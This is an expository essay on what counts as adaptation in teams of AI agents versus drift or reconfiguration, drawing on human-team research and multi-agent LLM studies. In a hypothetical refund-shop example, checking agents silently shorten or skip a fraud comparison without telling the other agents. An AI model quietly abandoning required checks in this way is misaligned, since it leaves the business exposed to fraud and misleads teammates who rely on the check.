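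Bedwell expected a change of membership to harm teams. In her emergency-room simulation, the 15 teams that replaced a member with someone who already knew the task improved by 0.13 points on average, while the 15 intact teams of three improved by 1.87. Between the change and the second round, members rated how various tasks and aspects of teamwork were related, and Bedwell calculated how similar their ratings were.

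Similarity between members' views did not explain the difference. Teams with a replaced member agreed about the task at least as well as intact teams, with an average correlation between members' answers of 0.42 compared with 0.32. Agreement about the task or about roles also did not predict how much a team improved. Bedwell then looked at what members thought of each other's personalities and found a few links, such as one between improvement and similar views of how agreeable each member was. But these links came from many exploratory tests on just 30 teams, and some changed when she used a different measure of similarity.

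The harm from replacing a member is uncertain. The p-value is 0.04 in the text and 0.09 in the table, which would fit a one-sided and a two-sided version of the same test. The range of plausible effects includes zero. Measuring adaptation as the second score minus the first is also a problem, because teams that did badly in the first round had more room to improve. Across all 60 teams, the correlation between the first score and the gain was −0.58. The teams that later received a new member happened to start higher than the intact ones, at 4.60 against 3.93, so the replacement may not explain all of the gap in improvement.

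The experiment with the sudden system breakdown measured the accuracy and the similarity of members' knowledge separately. Teams with more accurate knowledge of the task performed better both before and after the breakdown, but teams whose members had more similar knowledge did not adapt any better. Improving the teams' standardised communication neither reduced the drop in performance nor sped up the recovery. With only 20 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results make sense, because knowing the old strategy equally well doesn't help team members much when an unforeseen change forces them to revise it.

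The best evidence that shared understanding does help comes from Santos and colleagues, who tried to improve it. They worked with 44 teams of three in an emergency-management simulation and used concept mapping, in which members draw a joint diagram of the task, with ideas in boxes and lines showing how they relate. To agree on a drawing, people have to explain what they think and settle their differences. The researchers expected the exercise to reduce the drop after a change and speed up the recovery.

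They report that teams that had made a concept map regained their performance faster, and better mental models of the task appeared to account for part of this. The exercise also improved the teams' transactive memory, their knowledge of who knows what. A later analysis suggested that concept mapping worked only when it led to accurate models of the task, which agrees with the breakdown experiment.

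Even this experiment doesn't establish that better mental models speed up recovery, because the researchers controlled which teams drew a map but not which teams ended up with good models. Drawing a map together might also make members more willing to question a plan, or more aware that the task can be done in several ways, and either change could both speed up recovery and improve the models. Isolating the effect of the models would require changing them while keeping everything else about the team the same, which is very hard to do with people.

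The spaceship teams add to the doubt. Georganta reports that teams whose transactive memory improved during the fourth mission also had a better adaptation process, but the improvement accounted for only about 7% of the differences between teams and had no detectable link to the score. Santos and colleagues note that in the meta-analysis, by contrast, mental models of the task and transactive memory both predicted adaptive performance. A link across many studies deserves more weight than a null result from one small experiment, but such a correlation can also arise because able teams both understand their task and cope well with change.

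One way to reconcile the findings is to look at whether team members revise their mental models, instead of how similar those models are at one moment. Uitdewilligen, Waller and Pitariu argued in 2013 that adaptation depends on members' ability to update their models when the task changes, and the teams in their research that did so performed better afterwards. This would explain why similarity measured once predicts so little, since a team that has just agreed on a new model can score the same as one that has kept its old one.

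A test of adaptation that required similar mental models could therefore pass a team whose members agree on an outdated plan, or fail one that recovers well although each member understands only their own part. A test that required the full cycle in order would also fail some successful teams. Among the 27 spaceship teams with the top score, the direct sequence from planning to execution to learning occurred 11 times in the fourth mission, so at least 16 of those teams never completed it. They had destroyed the attacker in three minutes and had little time for reflection. It would have taken another mission to see what they had learned.

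## What separates adaptation from drift and from reconfiguration?

Neither similar mental models nor a completed cycle reliably identifies the teams that adapt, so it is more useful to look at how a change in behaviour came about, what it achieved and what it left behind. The six conditions that cover these points are one reading of Burke and colleagues' theory, not an established standard.

### Six conditions

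A group of agents has adapted in the full sense if it meets all of these conditions:

- Cue: the group registered a sign that its situation had changed.
- Update: its picture of the situation changed to match.
- Dependence: the new behaviour came about because of that update.
- Benefit: the team did better than it would have done without the new behaviour.
- Carry-over: what the group learned alters its next response.
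- Team level: the change was not the work of a single member or of an outside operator.

The requirements of a cue and a benefit come from the 2006 definition of team adaptation. *Helping Teams to Adapt* (Chen, 2020) quotes that definition, in which the team responds to "a salient cue or cue stream", so the cue need not be a single event. A rise in complaints from one a week to five would qualify, but a status field that no agent reads would not, because the group never registered the information in it.

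The definition requires a useful outcome but includes no baseline for judging usefulness. Suppose 2% of the shop's refunds arrived late before the payment provider introduced its limit, 20% would arrive late if the agents carried on as before, and bank transfers bring the figure down to 8%. The shop is doing worse than a month ago, but the new behaviour prevents 12 late refunds in every 100. A comparison with the past would miss this benefit. It would also lead us to credit a group whose scores rose only through practice, as those of the intact teams in Bedwell's emergency-room simulation probably did.

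Dependence is partly in the definition too, since "in response to" implies that the cue caused the change. The strict reading adds that the cue must cause the change by way of the group's assessment of its situation. Agents can write a correct diagnosis in their notes file and then do what they would have done anyway. In version C of the refund shop, the diagnosis seems to have mattered, because the agents divided the work by the size of the refund. If they had kept blaming expired cards, they would have had no reason to treat large refunds differently. This link can also fail in human teams. Chen reports that Frick and colleagues list 13 activities that may lead to maladaptation, including acting in a way that doesn't match the team's own plan.

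The update condition comes from the strict reading, since the 2006 definitions also accept a change that is only behavioural. It is weaker than that reading, though. The agents' models don't have to be similar, because the correct picture may be spread over several agents or be in the shared record. The group may also have expected the demand, so the hospital ward that reassigns its nurses for a forecast heatwave can meet the condition. But the new picture has to be accurate enough to guide the response. Agents that switch from blaming the customers to blaming expired cards don't meet the condition, because their new picture still doesn't match the situation.

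Some evidence suggests that updating matters in human teams. Chen rewarded some teams for cooperation and others for competition, and then changed their task. How much members updated their shared mental models accounted statistically for the link between reward type and the teams' adaptive strategies. As in the concept-mapping experiment, though, Chen controlled something that came before the updating and not the updating itself.

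The carry-over and team-level conditions come from the 2006 definition of the process, which describes a recursive cycle that emerges from what several members do. A group can therefore satisfy the definition of the result on one occasion without meeting either condition. Chen complains that most research on team adaptation is really about individuals who adapt. On her account, a team is an actor in its own right only if its members align their intentions with the team's, commit to joint action and develop relationships in which they depend on one another. That is a lot to establish about agents, so the team-level condition requires only that contributions from more than one member shaped the response.

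### The conditions in the refund shop

| Condition | Version A: operator adds routing rules | Version B: checks become shorter | Version C: agents find the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | No. Only the operator acted on the complaints | No. Nothing had changed | Yes. Three complaints and the "declined" status |
| Update | No. The agents received a rule, not a diagnosis | No | Yes. They identified a limit at 500 euros |
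| Dependence | No. The rule produced the new behaviour | No. The agents perhaps copied recent entries | Yes. They divided the work at the 500-euro line |
| Benefit | Yes | Not once the wrong payments surface | Yes |
| Carry-over | No. The rules cover only this problem | No. A habit persists, but no lesson | Probably. The next problem took one day, not nine |
| Team level | No | Yes. Two agents influenced each other | Yes. Four agents contributed |

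Version B meets the team-level condition because the habit spreads between the two checking agents through the notes file. So a change can be fully collective without being adaptation. Version B also shows why carry-over has to involve a lesson. Each shortened entry influences the next, so the group's past shapes its behaviour, but the agents have learned nothing about what the work requires.

"Reconfiguration" refers to what changed, namely roles, membership, tools or links, while "adaptation" and "drift" refer to how a change came about, so a reconfiguration can be part of either. Versions A and C both include a reconfiguration, but it is part of an adaptation only in version C. A group can also adapt without any reconfiguration, for example if the payment agent keeps its role but starts to read the status field every evening. Reconfiguration can also happen through drift, for example if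 one checking agent gradually ends up with all the easy claims without anyone having decided on this.

Some changes are neither adaptation nor drift. A group that diagnoses a problem correctly but then makes it worse has not adapted. It has not drifted either, because it changed its behaviour in response to its own assessment.

### How sensible shortcuts become drift

Nothing in particular prompted the shorter checks in version B. Real drift often starts with an accurate observation, which makes it harder to tell from adaptation.

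In 1994, US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, and 26 people died. In his study of the accident, Scott Snook introduced the term "practical drift" for "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes Snook's account of how it develops. An organisation designs its rules for the worst case, with many checks between units. On ordinary days most of these checks are unnecessary, and experienced staff notice this. Each unit finds its own shortcuts, which seem safer with each day that passes without an accident. Then a rare emergency forces the units to depend closely on one another again, and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

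The same could happen in the refund shop. Suppose one checking agent finds that comparing a claim with the customer's earlier refunds almost never reveals anything, so it stops making the comparison. Its observation is correct, and refunds go out sooner. But the payment agent still pays every approved claim as if someone had checked the earlier refunds, so the shop has no defence when fraudsters begin to submit repeated claims.

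This agent responded to a sign, and its picture of the work was accurate but limited. But the sign did not indicate a change, because the comparison had been just as unproductive on the first day. The other agents also never learned about the shortcut. In Bisbey's account, drifting teams fail in this way because members don't tell one another how they have changed their methods, so their mental models diverge while each member believes the team still shares one.

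Bisbey combines Snook's account with the 2006 theory and concludes that practical drift is an adaptive process. She calls it a maladaptation because it does not lead to a functional outcome. But if the outcome is the only difference, the classification depends on when someone assesses it. A shortcut that improves a team's results for years and then leads to an accident would count as adaptation until the accident and as maladaptation afterwards. Asking how the change came about avoids this reversal. Snook's account also implies that the benefit condition has to be measured over a period long enough to include the situations that the old procedure was meant for.

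Bisbey presents her model as a set of propositions for others to test, and notes that almost no empirical research had studied practical drift directly. Investigators knew about it only from accidents, so cases in which a shortcut did no harm are probably missing from the record.

### Definitions from other fields

Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, has one of the oldest definitions of adaptation. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, equated adaptation with stability. He considered behaviour adapted if it keeps essential variables, such as body temperature, within the limits that survival requires. By this definition, a thermostat helps its owner to adapt, and the load balancer's behaviour would also be adapted if queue length counted as an essential variable.

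Ashby's idea of an "ultrastable" system is more demanding because it involves two feedback loops. In the definition reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, the fast loop connects the system with its environment and corrects ordinary disturbances. The slower loop acts only occasionally, when certain variables go outside their limits, and changes the settings that determine how the fast loop reacts.

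Ashby compared an aircraft's automatic pilot with his homeostat, a machine he built with four connected magnets. In principle, either could keep a plane level in turbulent air. If someone connects the ailerons, the wing flaps that control roll, in reverse, the automatic pilot increases every roll instead of correcting it and never stops. The homeostat also makes the roll worse at first, but once the roll passes a limit, the homeostat's settings keep changing until one of them levels the plane.

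Di Paolo (2006) explains that Ashby had in mind both frequent small disturbances and occasional lasting changes in conditions. In the refund shop, Monday's rush is a frequent disturbance, and the provider's limit is a lasting change. A group with only a fast loop would keep sending the same large refund.

The homeostat responds to a cue and benefits from its response, but it doesn't work out what has gone wrong. It steps through values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers until its magnets settle. It also lacks carry-over. Ashby acknowledged that if it adapted to one environment, then to another, and then returned to the first, it had to start again. A group of agents that solved each problem by trying things at random would have the same weakness.

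Software engineers have tried to build the missing assessment into the loop. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed systems that manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. Each component has a program that monitors it and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a response and executes it, using shared knowledge. These steps correspond closely to the first three phases of the 2006 cycle. The design has no separate learning step, although Kephart and Chess expected such systems to keep records and learn to tune themselves.

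They also describe a component that detects a failing supplier and finds a new one without trying to diagnose the fault. This example helps show how much the update condition should require. If the refund shop's payment agent switched to another provider as soon as payments failed, its picture would have changed only from "this provider pays" to "this provider doesn't pay". That change is enough to explain the switch, so the agent should count as meeting the condition. It would need a diagnosis if the other provider had the same limit.

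Bruni, Corradini and colleagues later tried to define adaptive software by its internal structure in *A Conceptual Framework for Adaptation* (2012), and expanded their proposal in *A White Box Perspective on Behavioural Adaptation* (2015). They object to the common definition of a self-adaptive system as one that modifies its behaviour in response to changes in its environment, because almost any program does that, including one that takes a different branch when a variable changes.

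They solve this by singling out some of a program's data as control data, which govern how the program behaves. Adaptation is then any change to the control data while the program runs. A component is adaptable if its control data can change at runtime, adaptive if they do change in some execution, and self-adaptive if the component changes them itself. The designer decides which data count as control data. For example, suppose a robot joins up with other robots if a hill is too steep and otherwise goes on alone. Whether this is adaptation depends on whether the designer has declared "the hill is too steep" to be control data.

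In the refund shop, the routing rules and the notes file are natural candidates for control data. Version A is then adaptive, because an operator changed the rules, and version C is self-adaptive. The definition distinguishes these two versions very well, but it also makes version B self-adaptive, because the agents' own shortened entries change how they work. Bruni and colleagues say explicitly that their definition is not concerned with what caused the modification, and it applies whether or not the modification helped. Their definition is closer to what team researchers call reconfiguration than to what they call adaptation.

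Control data is also harder to separate from ordinary data in a language model than in a robot with fixed rules, because any text in an agent's context can affect what it does next. A customer's complaint is ordinary data when the agent answers it, but it may also change how the agent handles all later cases.

Organisation theorists have put more emphasis on intention. *Organizational Adaptation* (Sarta, Durand and Vergne, 2021) draws on 443 articles to define adaptation as intentional decision-making by an organisation's members that leads to observable actions aimed at reducing the distance between the organisation and its economic and institutional environments. This definition rules out drift, which nobody decides on, and it rules out version A as long as the operator is not a member. A failed attempt still counts as adaptation because the actions only have to aim at a better fit.

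Intention is difficult to establish in an AI agent, and people disagree about whether agents have intentions at all. The dependence condition requires that the agents would have acted differently if their assessment had been different. It serves much of the same purpose as a requirement of intention, but an analyst can investigate it without knowing what, if anything, the agents intended.

Vergne and Depeyre (2016), in *How do Firms Adapt?*, contrast two explanations of how companies adapt. One emphasises managers' attention to changes in the environment, and the other the rearrangement of a company's assets. For a team, these correspond roughly to update and reconfiguration. A team has adapted only if its reconfiguration depends on the update, so agents that notice a problem but don't change their work have not adapted, and neither have agents that rearrange their work for unrelated reasons.

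### Hard cases

Drift sometimes helps. Suppose the checking agents gradually stop comparing claims with earlier refunds, as in version B, but in the same weeks, without their knowledge, the shop happens to close the loophole that allowed repeated claims. Their cases close faster and wrong payments don't increase, so the group benefits. The change would count as adaptation if the outcome were the only criterion, but it fails the cue, update and dependence conditions. Malle and Knobe, whose 1997 analysis of intentional action Chen summarises, treat skill as one requirement for acting intentionally. By that standard, someone who wants a coin to land on heads and gets heads has not produced the result intentionally, and the refund agents were lucky in much the same way.

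The drift can later turn into adaptation. This happens if the agents notice that short checks have not led to more wrong payments, find out that the loophole has gone, and adopt the short check for that reason. They behave as they did the week before, but they now act on an assessment instead of out of habit, so they would have a reason to bring the old check back if the loophole opened again.

Selection makes the boundary less clear. Suppose the shop's software deletes any entry in the notes file that led to a complaint, and the agents copy whatever remains. Good practices would then accumulate even though no agent worked out why they were good. Ashby would probably have called this adaptation, because the homeostat also keeps what works and discards the rest. The six conditions exclude it because it involves no update. The disagreement is about what the word "adaptation" should cover. A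 reader who agrees with Ashby can drop the update condition, but can then claim only that the group improves by trial and error.

Bad luck causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agents in version C diagnose the limit and switch to bank transfers, but the bank's system then fails for a week, and more refunds arrive late than if the agents had done nothing. Sarta, Durand and Vergne's definition would still count this as adaptation, because the agents were aiming for a better fit. The 2006 definition would not. Judging the decision by its likely result instead of its actual result would let the agents qualify, but it would also let a group qualify with good plans alone. It is more accurate to say that adaptive team performance took place and team adaptation did not. A single failure like this is weak evidence against the group, as long as the agents respond well to the bank's breakdown.

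Sometimes one agent does all the assessing. Suppose the coordinator reads every message and log, identifies the limit by itself and sends new instructions, which the other four agents follow. No outsider is involved and the whole group benefits, so this meets the definition of the result. But only the coordinator adapts. The other agents carry out its decision, contributing no more than simple programs could.

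A group with a strong leader can still show team adaptation, since the 2006 theory includes leadership in plan execution. If the writing agent decides to report the three complaints and a checking agent rejects the explanation about expired cards, the response depends on several members even though the coordinator makes the final decision. In practice, groups differ in how much they depend on the coordinator, and this affects what the shop can rely on. If the coordinator does all the assessing, the group loses the ability to adapt when the shop replaces the coordinator with a weaker model.

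Finally, counting the operator as a sixth member of the team would not make version A meet the team-level condition, because the operator did all the assessing. A group with an all-knowing coordinator fails the condition for the same reason. The operator could still be a team member, since a team can include both people and agents, and an operator who works with the agents every day, shares their goal and depends on their reports meets the usual definition.

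If the agents had supplied part of the diagnosis, the mixed team would pass. The finding would then apply to all six members, so it wouldn't justify removing the operator and relying on the other five. Analysts should therefore decide who belongs to the team before they look at the results. They should also distinguish setting goals from solving problems. The administrators in Kephart and Chess's proposal set the goals, but that doesn't make the system's responses their work.

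### Is good performance enough?

The owner of the shop may object that customers want their money, and if large refunds arrive on time, it doesn't matter how the agents represented the problem or which of them solved it. This objection is partly right, because outcomes are easier to measure than the causes of behaviour, and an agent's written explanation may not reflect what determined its actions. Researchers who insist on judging a group by its inner states could end up rejecting one that works well because it doesn't resemble a human team.

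The main reply is that performance on one change does not reliably predict performance on the next. Ashby's automatic pilot and his homeostat would both keep a plane level in ordinary turbulence, so a score for steady flight would not distinguish them until someone reversed the ailerons. Similarly, large refunds arrive in both versions A and C of the refund shop, but only the agents in version C have any experience of finding a cause. Practical drift is an even clearer example, because a team's record may be excellent right up to the emergency.

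Research on human teams supports this reply only indirectly. *Team Adaptation in Context* proposes that the value of particular team processes depends on the kind of change. If so, a team's success with a new task would be a poor guide to how it copes with losing members. In the spaceship experiment, earlier surprises did not help teams against the stronger attacker. Neither directly measures how well a team's score after one change predicts its score after another.

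Conant and Ashby (1970) showed that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. They concluded that making a model is necessary. But their theorem applies only to such regulators, and a designer could build the matching structure in from the start. It therefore doesn't establish that a group has to update its picture while it works, or that several members have to take part.

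The owner could reply that the shop should then judge the agents on many changes instead of one. A group that recovered from a long and varied series of unannounced changes would indeed deserve trust, however it managed this, and its record would also be good evidence of something like carry-over. But most deployments will not provide such a series. A refund shop may face only a few lasting changes in a year, and the next may be of a new kind.

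With so few cases, evidence about how the agents arrived at a response helps predict what they will do when their rules no longer fit. None of the conditions requires consciousness or human-like understanding. An analyst could investigate the update and dependence conditions by giving a copy of the group a false diagnosis and checking whether its response changes.

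## What could count as shared understanding among AI agents, and how does it differ from the human kind?

Under the update condition, a group's understanding of its situation can be spread across several members or stored in a shared record. In human groups, researchers look for this understanding in what the members know. In groups of AI agents, there are more places to look, and these differ in how they change and how strongly they affect what the agents do.

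In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) apply the word "understanding" to agents only in an operational sense, to mean the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces in relation to the team's work. By this standard, the five refund agents share an understanding of the payment provider's limit if they have the information and act on it in compatible ways, whatever goes on inside the model.

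### Where a common picture could be

Agents that run on the same model have the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to any text. The weights give the refund agents the same general knowledge of refunds and the same habits of interpretation. But weights normally stay fixed while a group works, so they can't contain information about a limit that a payment provider introduced last week.

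Overlapping contexts change much faster, because the surrounding software adds every new message and tool result. They also affect behaviour more directly than anything else the agents share, apart from the weights. Even so, an agent may make little use of information in its context. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) told every team member which agent had expert information. The members could also read that agent's arguments, yet the teams did considerably worse than the expert alone.

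A shared record changes when someone writes to it, outlasts any one agent's context, and affects only the agents that read the relevant entry. Lindley and colleagues describe their own working environment, a store of goals, specifications and meeting records that people and agents used between March and October 2026. The agents consulted the written goals first, but these often stayed the same while the people's thinking changed. The store also held 186 meeting transcripts, which made it hard to tell what was current. An agent could therefore act on information that everyone shared but that was out of date.

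Finally, an observer or another agent can infer from an agent's messages what that agent takes to be true. This inference can change with every message and may be wrong. Agents act on it only if they make it themselves or a program supplies it.

To meet the update and dependence conditions, a common picture must change after a cue and affect what the agents do. Three systems from 2025 and 2026 include a component meant to do both.

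### A task graph that the agents revise

Mieczkowski and colleagues built their task graph for teams of five as part of a system called LATTE. The lead agent draws a first version of the graph, and the team then works in rounds. In each round, the software checks whether any worker has stalled and finds the subtasks that are ready to start. It activates only the agents that have something to do, and these work in parallel.

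The agents can change the graph in seven ways. Any agent can add a subtask it discovers. A worker can claim a subtask that is ready or mark its own as complete. The lead can assign a subtask, take one back from a slow worker, force one to close, or order a check of finished work. For instance, a worker preparing a dataset for analysis may discover that the data need two separate analyses and add both to the graph. The lead then assigns them to two other workers, who change what they do because of something only the first worker had seen.

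Mieczkowski and colleagues ran 300 trials with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on three programming tasks. They compared LATTE with four other arrangements. In one, the lead drew the graph at the start and nobody could change it later. Comparing LATTE with this fixed graph comes close to a causal test of whether agents act on the updated record. The table shows the reported average accuracy.

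| Task | Graph that agents can revise | Frozen graph |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing an unfamiliar dataset | 96% | 88% |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 100% | 44% |
| Extending a software library | 40% | 40% |
| All three | 79.7% | 57.6% |

The tie on the third task supports the idea that updating matters. The agents knew from the start which functions the library needed, so the first graph could be almost complete and later discoveries added little to it.

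However, freezing the graph both kept the agents' picture out of date and prevented the lead from taking work back from slow agents, which the lead did in 36% of the LATTE trials. Some of the difference may come from this flexibility. A graph is also not essential for good results. Five peers without one reached 73.9%, not significantly lower than LATTE's score, although they overwrote one another's work 35.4 times per trial, compared with 4.3 under LATTE.

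The tasks did not change during a trial. The bugs were in the code from the beginning, and the agents gradually found out what the job involved. This is good evidence that a group can revise its shared understanding and benefit from doing so, but the experiment did not test whether the group would notice a new demand. It also did not test whether shared understanding carries over from one trial to the next, since every trial began with a new graph.

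### A list of lessons about communication

The task graph contains knowledge of the work. Psychologists also look at what team members know about working together, which is closer to what agents store in a system called LIET. Li, Bai and colleagues developed LIET for simulated household chores, such as finding three forks and a plate and putting them in the dishwasher (*Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team*, 2025).

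Each agent first learns something individually. The researchers train a small language model on records of exploration, so that it can estimate how many steps an action will take. The agents consult these estimates when they plan. As a team, they also maintain a list of tips on how to communicate, which changes in four steps:

1. One agent, Alice, writes a message to her teammate Bob, using the goal, her own progress and the current list.
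2. Bob takes the message into account when he chooses his next action.
3. Bob may then consider how the message could have been more useful to him. For this step, the software also gives him details such as Alice's current plans.
4. He rewrites the list, and both agents use the new version for their next messages.

The receiver reflects, rather than the sender, because it can best identify what information it was missing. In the refund shop, the agent that writes to customers might report only that someone is unhappy. The payment agent could add a tip that such reports should include the order number and approval date, which would make the next report easier to act on.

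Pairs of GPT-4o agents needed 40.3 steps on average to finish a task. When the researchers removed the reflection and used a fixed template for messages, the average rose to 49.3. It rose to 52.7 when they kept the list but removed the individual cost estimates. Both parts seem to help, the individual part at least as much as the team part. However, the test set had only ten episodes, and the comparison has no margins of error.

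The result also does not show why the list helps. The list may contain good advice that a person could have written in advance, in which case updating it would not matter. Comparing the evolving list with a good fixed list would settle this. Part of the improvement may also come from information that a human teammate would not have had, because the software shows Bob some of Alice's plans.

### A number for understanding

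Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, simulate software teams in which messages and meetings take up working time. They introduce the Alignment Factor as a stand-in for a shared mental model. Each agent has one for each of its tasks, between 0.01 and 1, and every agent starts at 0.3. When an agent receives a message, the simulator judges how far it fills a gap in the agent's knowledge, how relevant it is and whether the agent can act on it. The simulator then raises the factor by an amount Δ of up to 0.5:

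new factor = the smaller of 1 and (old factor + Δ)

The factor also determines how fast the agent works:

effective progress = hours worked × factor

An agent that starts at 0.3 and works for ten hours therefore makes three hours' progress. If a half-hour meeting first raises its factor to 0.6, the same ten hours produce six. The agent has a reason to ask for help, but not to keep asking, since communication takes time away from work.

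On a nominally 40-hour task, teams that weighed these costs finished in 24.75 hours on average, compared with 33.5 hours for teams that didn't communicate and 28 for teams that communicated freely. The free communicators had a higher average factor, 0.65 compared with 0.55, but the extra alignment saved less time than it took to reach. The paper's summary reports over 40% higher efficiency than unconstrained interaction, but the main results for GPT-4o show an advantage of only 9% to 13%.

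The second formula builds into the simulation a link between shared understanding and faster work, so these experiments can show how agents behave if that link exists, but not whether it does. For example, meetings raised the factor most, by 0.27 on average, while progress reports had no immediate effect on it.

The factor also doesn't measure shared understanding. It measures how well each agent understands its own task, so two agents could both have a factor of 0.8 while holding incompatible views of how their parts fit together. To find that out, an analyst would have to compare the agents' beliefs, which the factor doesn't record.

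For a study of adaptation, the biggest problem with the published formula is that the factor can never fall. The instructions to the scoring model allow a decrease after a confusing message, but neither they nor the formula lower the factor when a change in the world makes an agent's picture of it wrong. If the refund agents all had a factor of 1 the day before the provider introduced its limit, they would still have it the day after.

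### Finding mismatches in what team members say

A more direct approach is to reconstruct each member's beliefs from the conversation and compare them. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested whether language models can do this for human teams. They used six recorded dialogues, 1,142 utterances in total, in which a searcher walked through a set of rooms while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions over an audio link.

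Three models read the transcripts and noted after each utterance what each person believed, wanted to achieve and had agreed to do. Two people did the same from the dialogue alone. To find out what was true, two people then repeated the work with videos from the searcher's head camera and the director's screen. A language model acting as judge compared the other versions with the video-based one and sorted the discrepancies into four types:

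- A belief contradiction occurs when the two team members hold opposing beliefs, for example about which room contains the green box.
- An omission is a missing belief or goal.
- An unsupported belief is one that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes.
- A false belief is one that the evidence shows to be wrong.

The models often added beliefs that the evidence didn't support. Across the six dialogues, the judge counted 233 such beliefs in the human version and between 446 and 1,510 in the models' versions. The models' errors clustered around references to locations and around hesitations and other irregularities of speech. A reader of the transcript has to guess what "the one on the left" refers to, though it may be clear to a person in the room.

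The totals are much less reliable than this pattern. When the researchers checked the judges on one dialogue, the judges were right about 73% to 88% of the discrepancies they identified in the models' versions, but only 52% of those in the human version. Each model also judged its own notes, so a model with a high count may simply have been a stricter judge. More capable models have since succeeded all three that were tested (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of Gemma with about 8.5 billion parameters), so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

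Even with better models, messages would still leave out much of what their senders know. In the refund shop, the word "declined" appears in the payment agent's tool result, and an observer who reads only the messages will miss it until the agent reports it. With AI agents, however, the observer can usually also read their contexts, which include information the messages omit.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, later applied the four types to 20 human pairs. The partners stood on the same virtual tower, where one had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, and the other had binoculars but no descriptions. A language model found 1,447 discrepancies, mostly omissions, across four eight-minute levels. Pairs that averaged more discrepancies in the first three levels also tended to have more in the fourth (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers note that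 this could just mean some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others.

They also asked whether the discrepancies matter for performance, but compared only two pairs, which is far too few to establish a link. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 on finding targets, and the other scored 5.

Counting omissions would be misleading in many agent groups. LATTE deliberately gives each worker only a small part of the information, so the workers' beliefs would have many omissions even when the group was working well. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz accept that omissions may be tolerable when members can get the missing knowledge on demand. Contradictions are a better warning sign. If one checking agent sends large refunds by bank transfer and the payment agent pays the same refunds by card, some customers will get their money twice.

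### How agents differ from human team members

Suppose large refunds have started to fail and an analyst asks each refund agent for the most likely cause. Four out of five name a limit at the provider. In a human team, this agreement would suggest that the members had discussed the problem. But copies of one model that see the same complaints may give the same answer before exchanging any messages. People who trained together also share assumptions, but they don't start out as copies of one another.

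The analyst can check whether agreement within the group reflects learning by asking new copies that have the same instructions and case files but none of the group's history. If 75% of the new copies also name a limit, then 80% agreement within the group is very weak evidence that the team has learned anything. An increase from 20% to 80% would be much stronger evidence. Even this would not show that the agents are right, since copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. This is another reason not to test for adaptation in agents by measuring how similar their mental models are. Such similarity predicted little in several human experiments.

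Copying also lets researchers change what a team knows and leave everything else alone, which was impossible in the concept-mapping experiment. A researcher can save the entire group just before a decision and run it again with a single change. If the notes file contains an entry that the provider rejects refunds above 500 euros, the researcher can delete that entry in one copy and change the figure to 300 in another. If the agents in the second copy then send refunds above 300 euros by bank transfer, they are acting on the entry. If all copies behave alike, something else is causing the response.

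Such tests have practical problems. Language models usually involve some randomness, so researchers have to run each version many times. The deleted information may remain in an agent's context, or the agents may see that an edited entry conflicts with the other evidence and ignore it. Researchers also can't copy the payment provider, so they have to simulate it. Still, they can run these tests on agents, whereas nobody can delete one belief from a clerk's memory.

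The same feature makes learning fragile. Kim, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* that systems typically discard the record of how an agent carried out a task, or leave it with that agent alone, so new agents have to find the same solutions again. An agent can also lose what it learned during a single long run, because its context has a limited size and the software eventually has to drop or condense older text. A person who forgets a lesson often retains some of it, whereas an agent whose context is reset is more like a new colleague with the same education but no experience of the job, unless it reads a record of the lesson.

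Storing more lessons does not always help a team. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* tested how often a system should turn its experiences into general procedures. In one set of programming tasks, teams without any memory averaged 48.0. Teams that drew general lessons after every five episodes scored 49.4, but those that did so after every two scored only 45.1. The paper attributes the lower score to procedures based on too little evidence. The differences are small and reported without margins of error, but they suggest that drawing lessons too early can leave a team worse off than having no memory.

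What agents say about their beliefs can also mislead. In one discussion that Pappu and colleagues recorded, four agents had to rank equipment for survival on the Moon. The expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list. Another agent said the expert had raised valid points, but proposed moving the unit up anyway as a compromise. An analyst who looked only for agreement in the messages might have concluded that the group had accepted the expert's view.

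Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models, when writing turns in a conversation, produce fewer of the questions and acknowledgements that people use to make sure they have understood one another. The models seem to write as if common ground already exists. Fluent exchanges between agents are therefore poor evidence that they mean the same thing.

People's reports are unreliable too, as the business game showed, but with agents, researchers can change the supposed belief and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

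### Do agents know who knows what?

A group can coordinate well even when its members know different things, as long as each knows whom to ask. Wegner called this transactive memory in 1987. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) describes its three processes, in which members learn how expertise is distributed, keep track of who knows what, and get information through the right person. For example, a refund agent might not know how to read the provider's status field but know that the payment agent can.

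In human organisations, this knowledge is hard to maintain. *Hivemind* (2026) reports that people stop updating a directory of expertise when their workload increases, and eventually abandon it. It gives this as the main reason such systems have not spread beyond small, stable teams. Agents might have an advantage here, because software could easily update a directory after every task.

The term "transactive memory" refers to different things in different agent systems. Kim and colleagues use it for a shared store of past task runs. Other agents can retrieve a useful example from the store without knowing who produced it, so it is closer to a library than to a directory of who knows what. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), the term refers to a running summary of what the agents agree on, what is still open and who seems to have relevant expertise. Only the part about expertise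 records which agent knows what.

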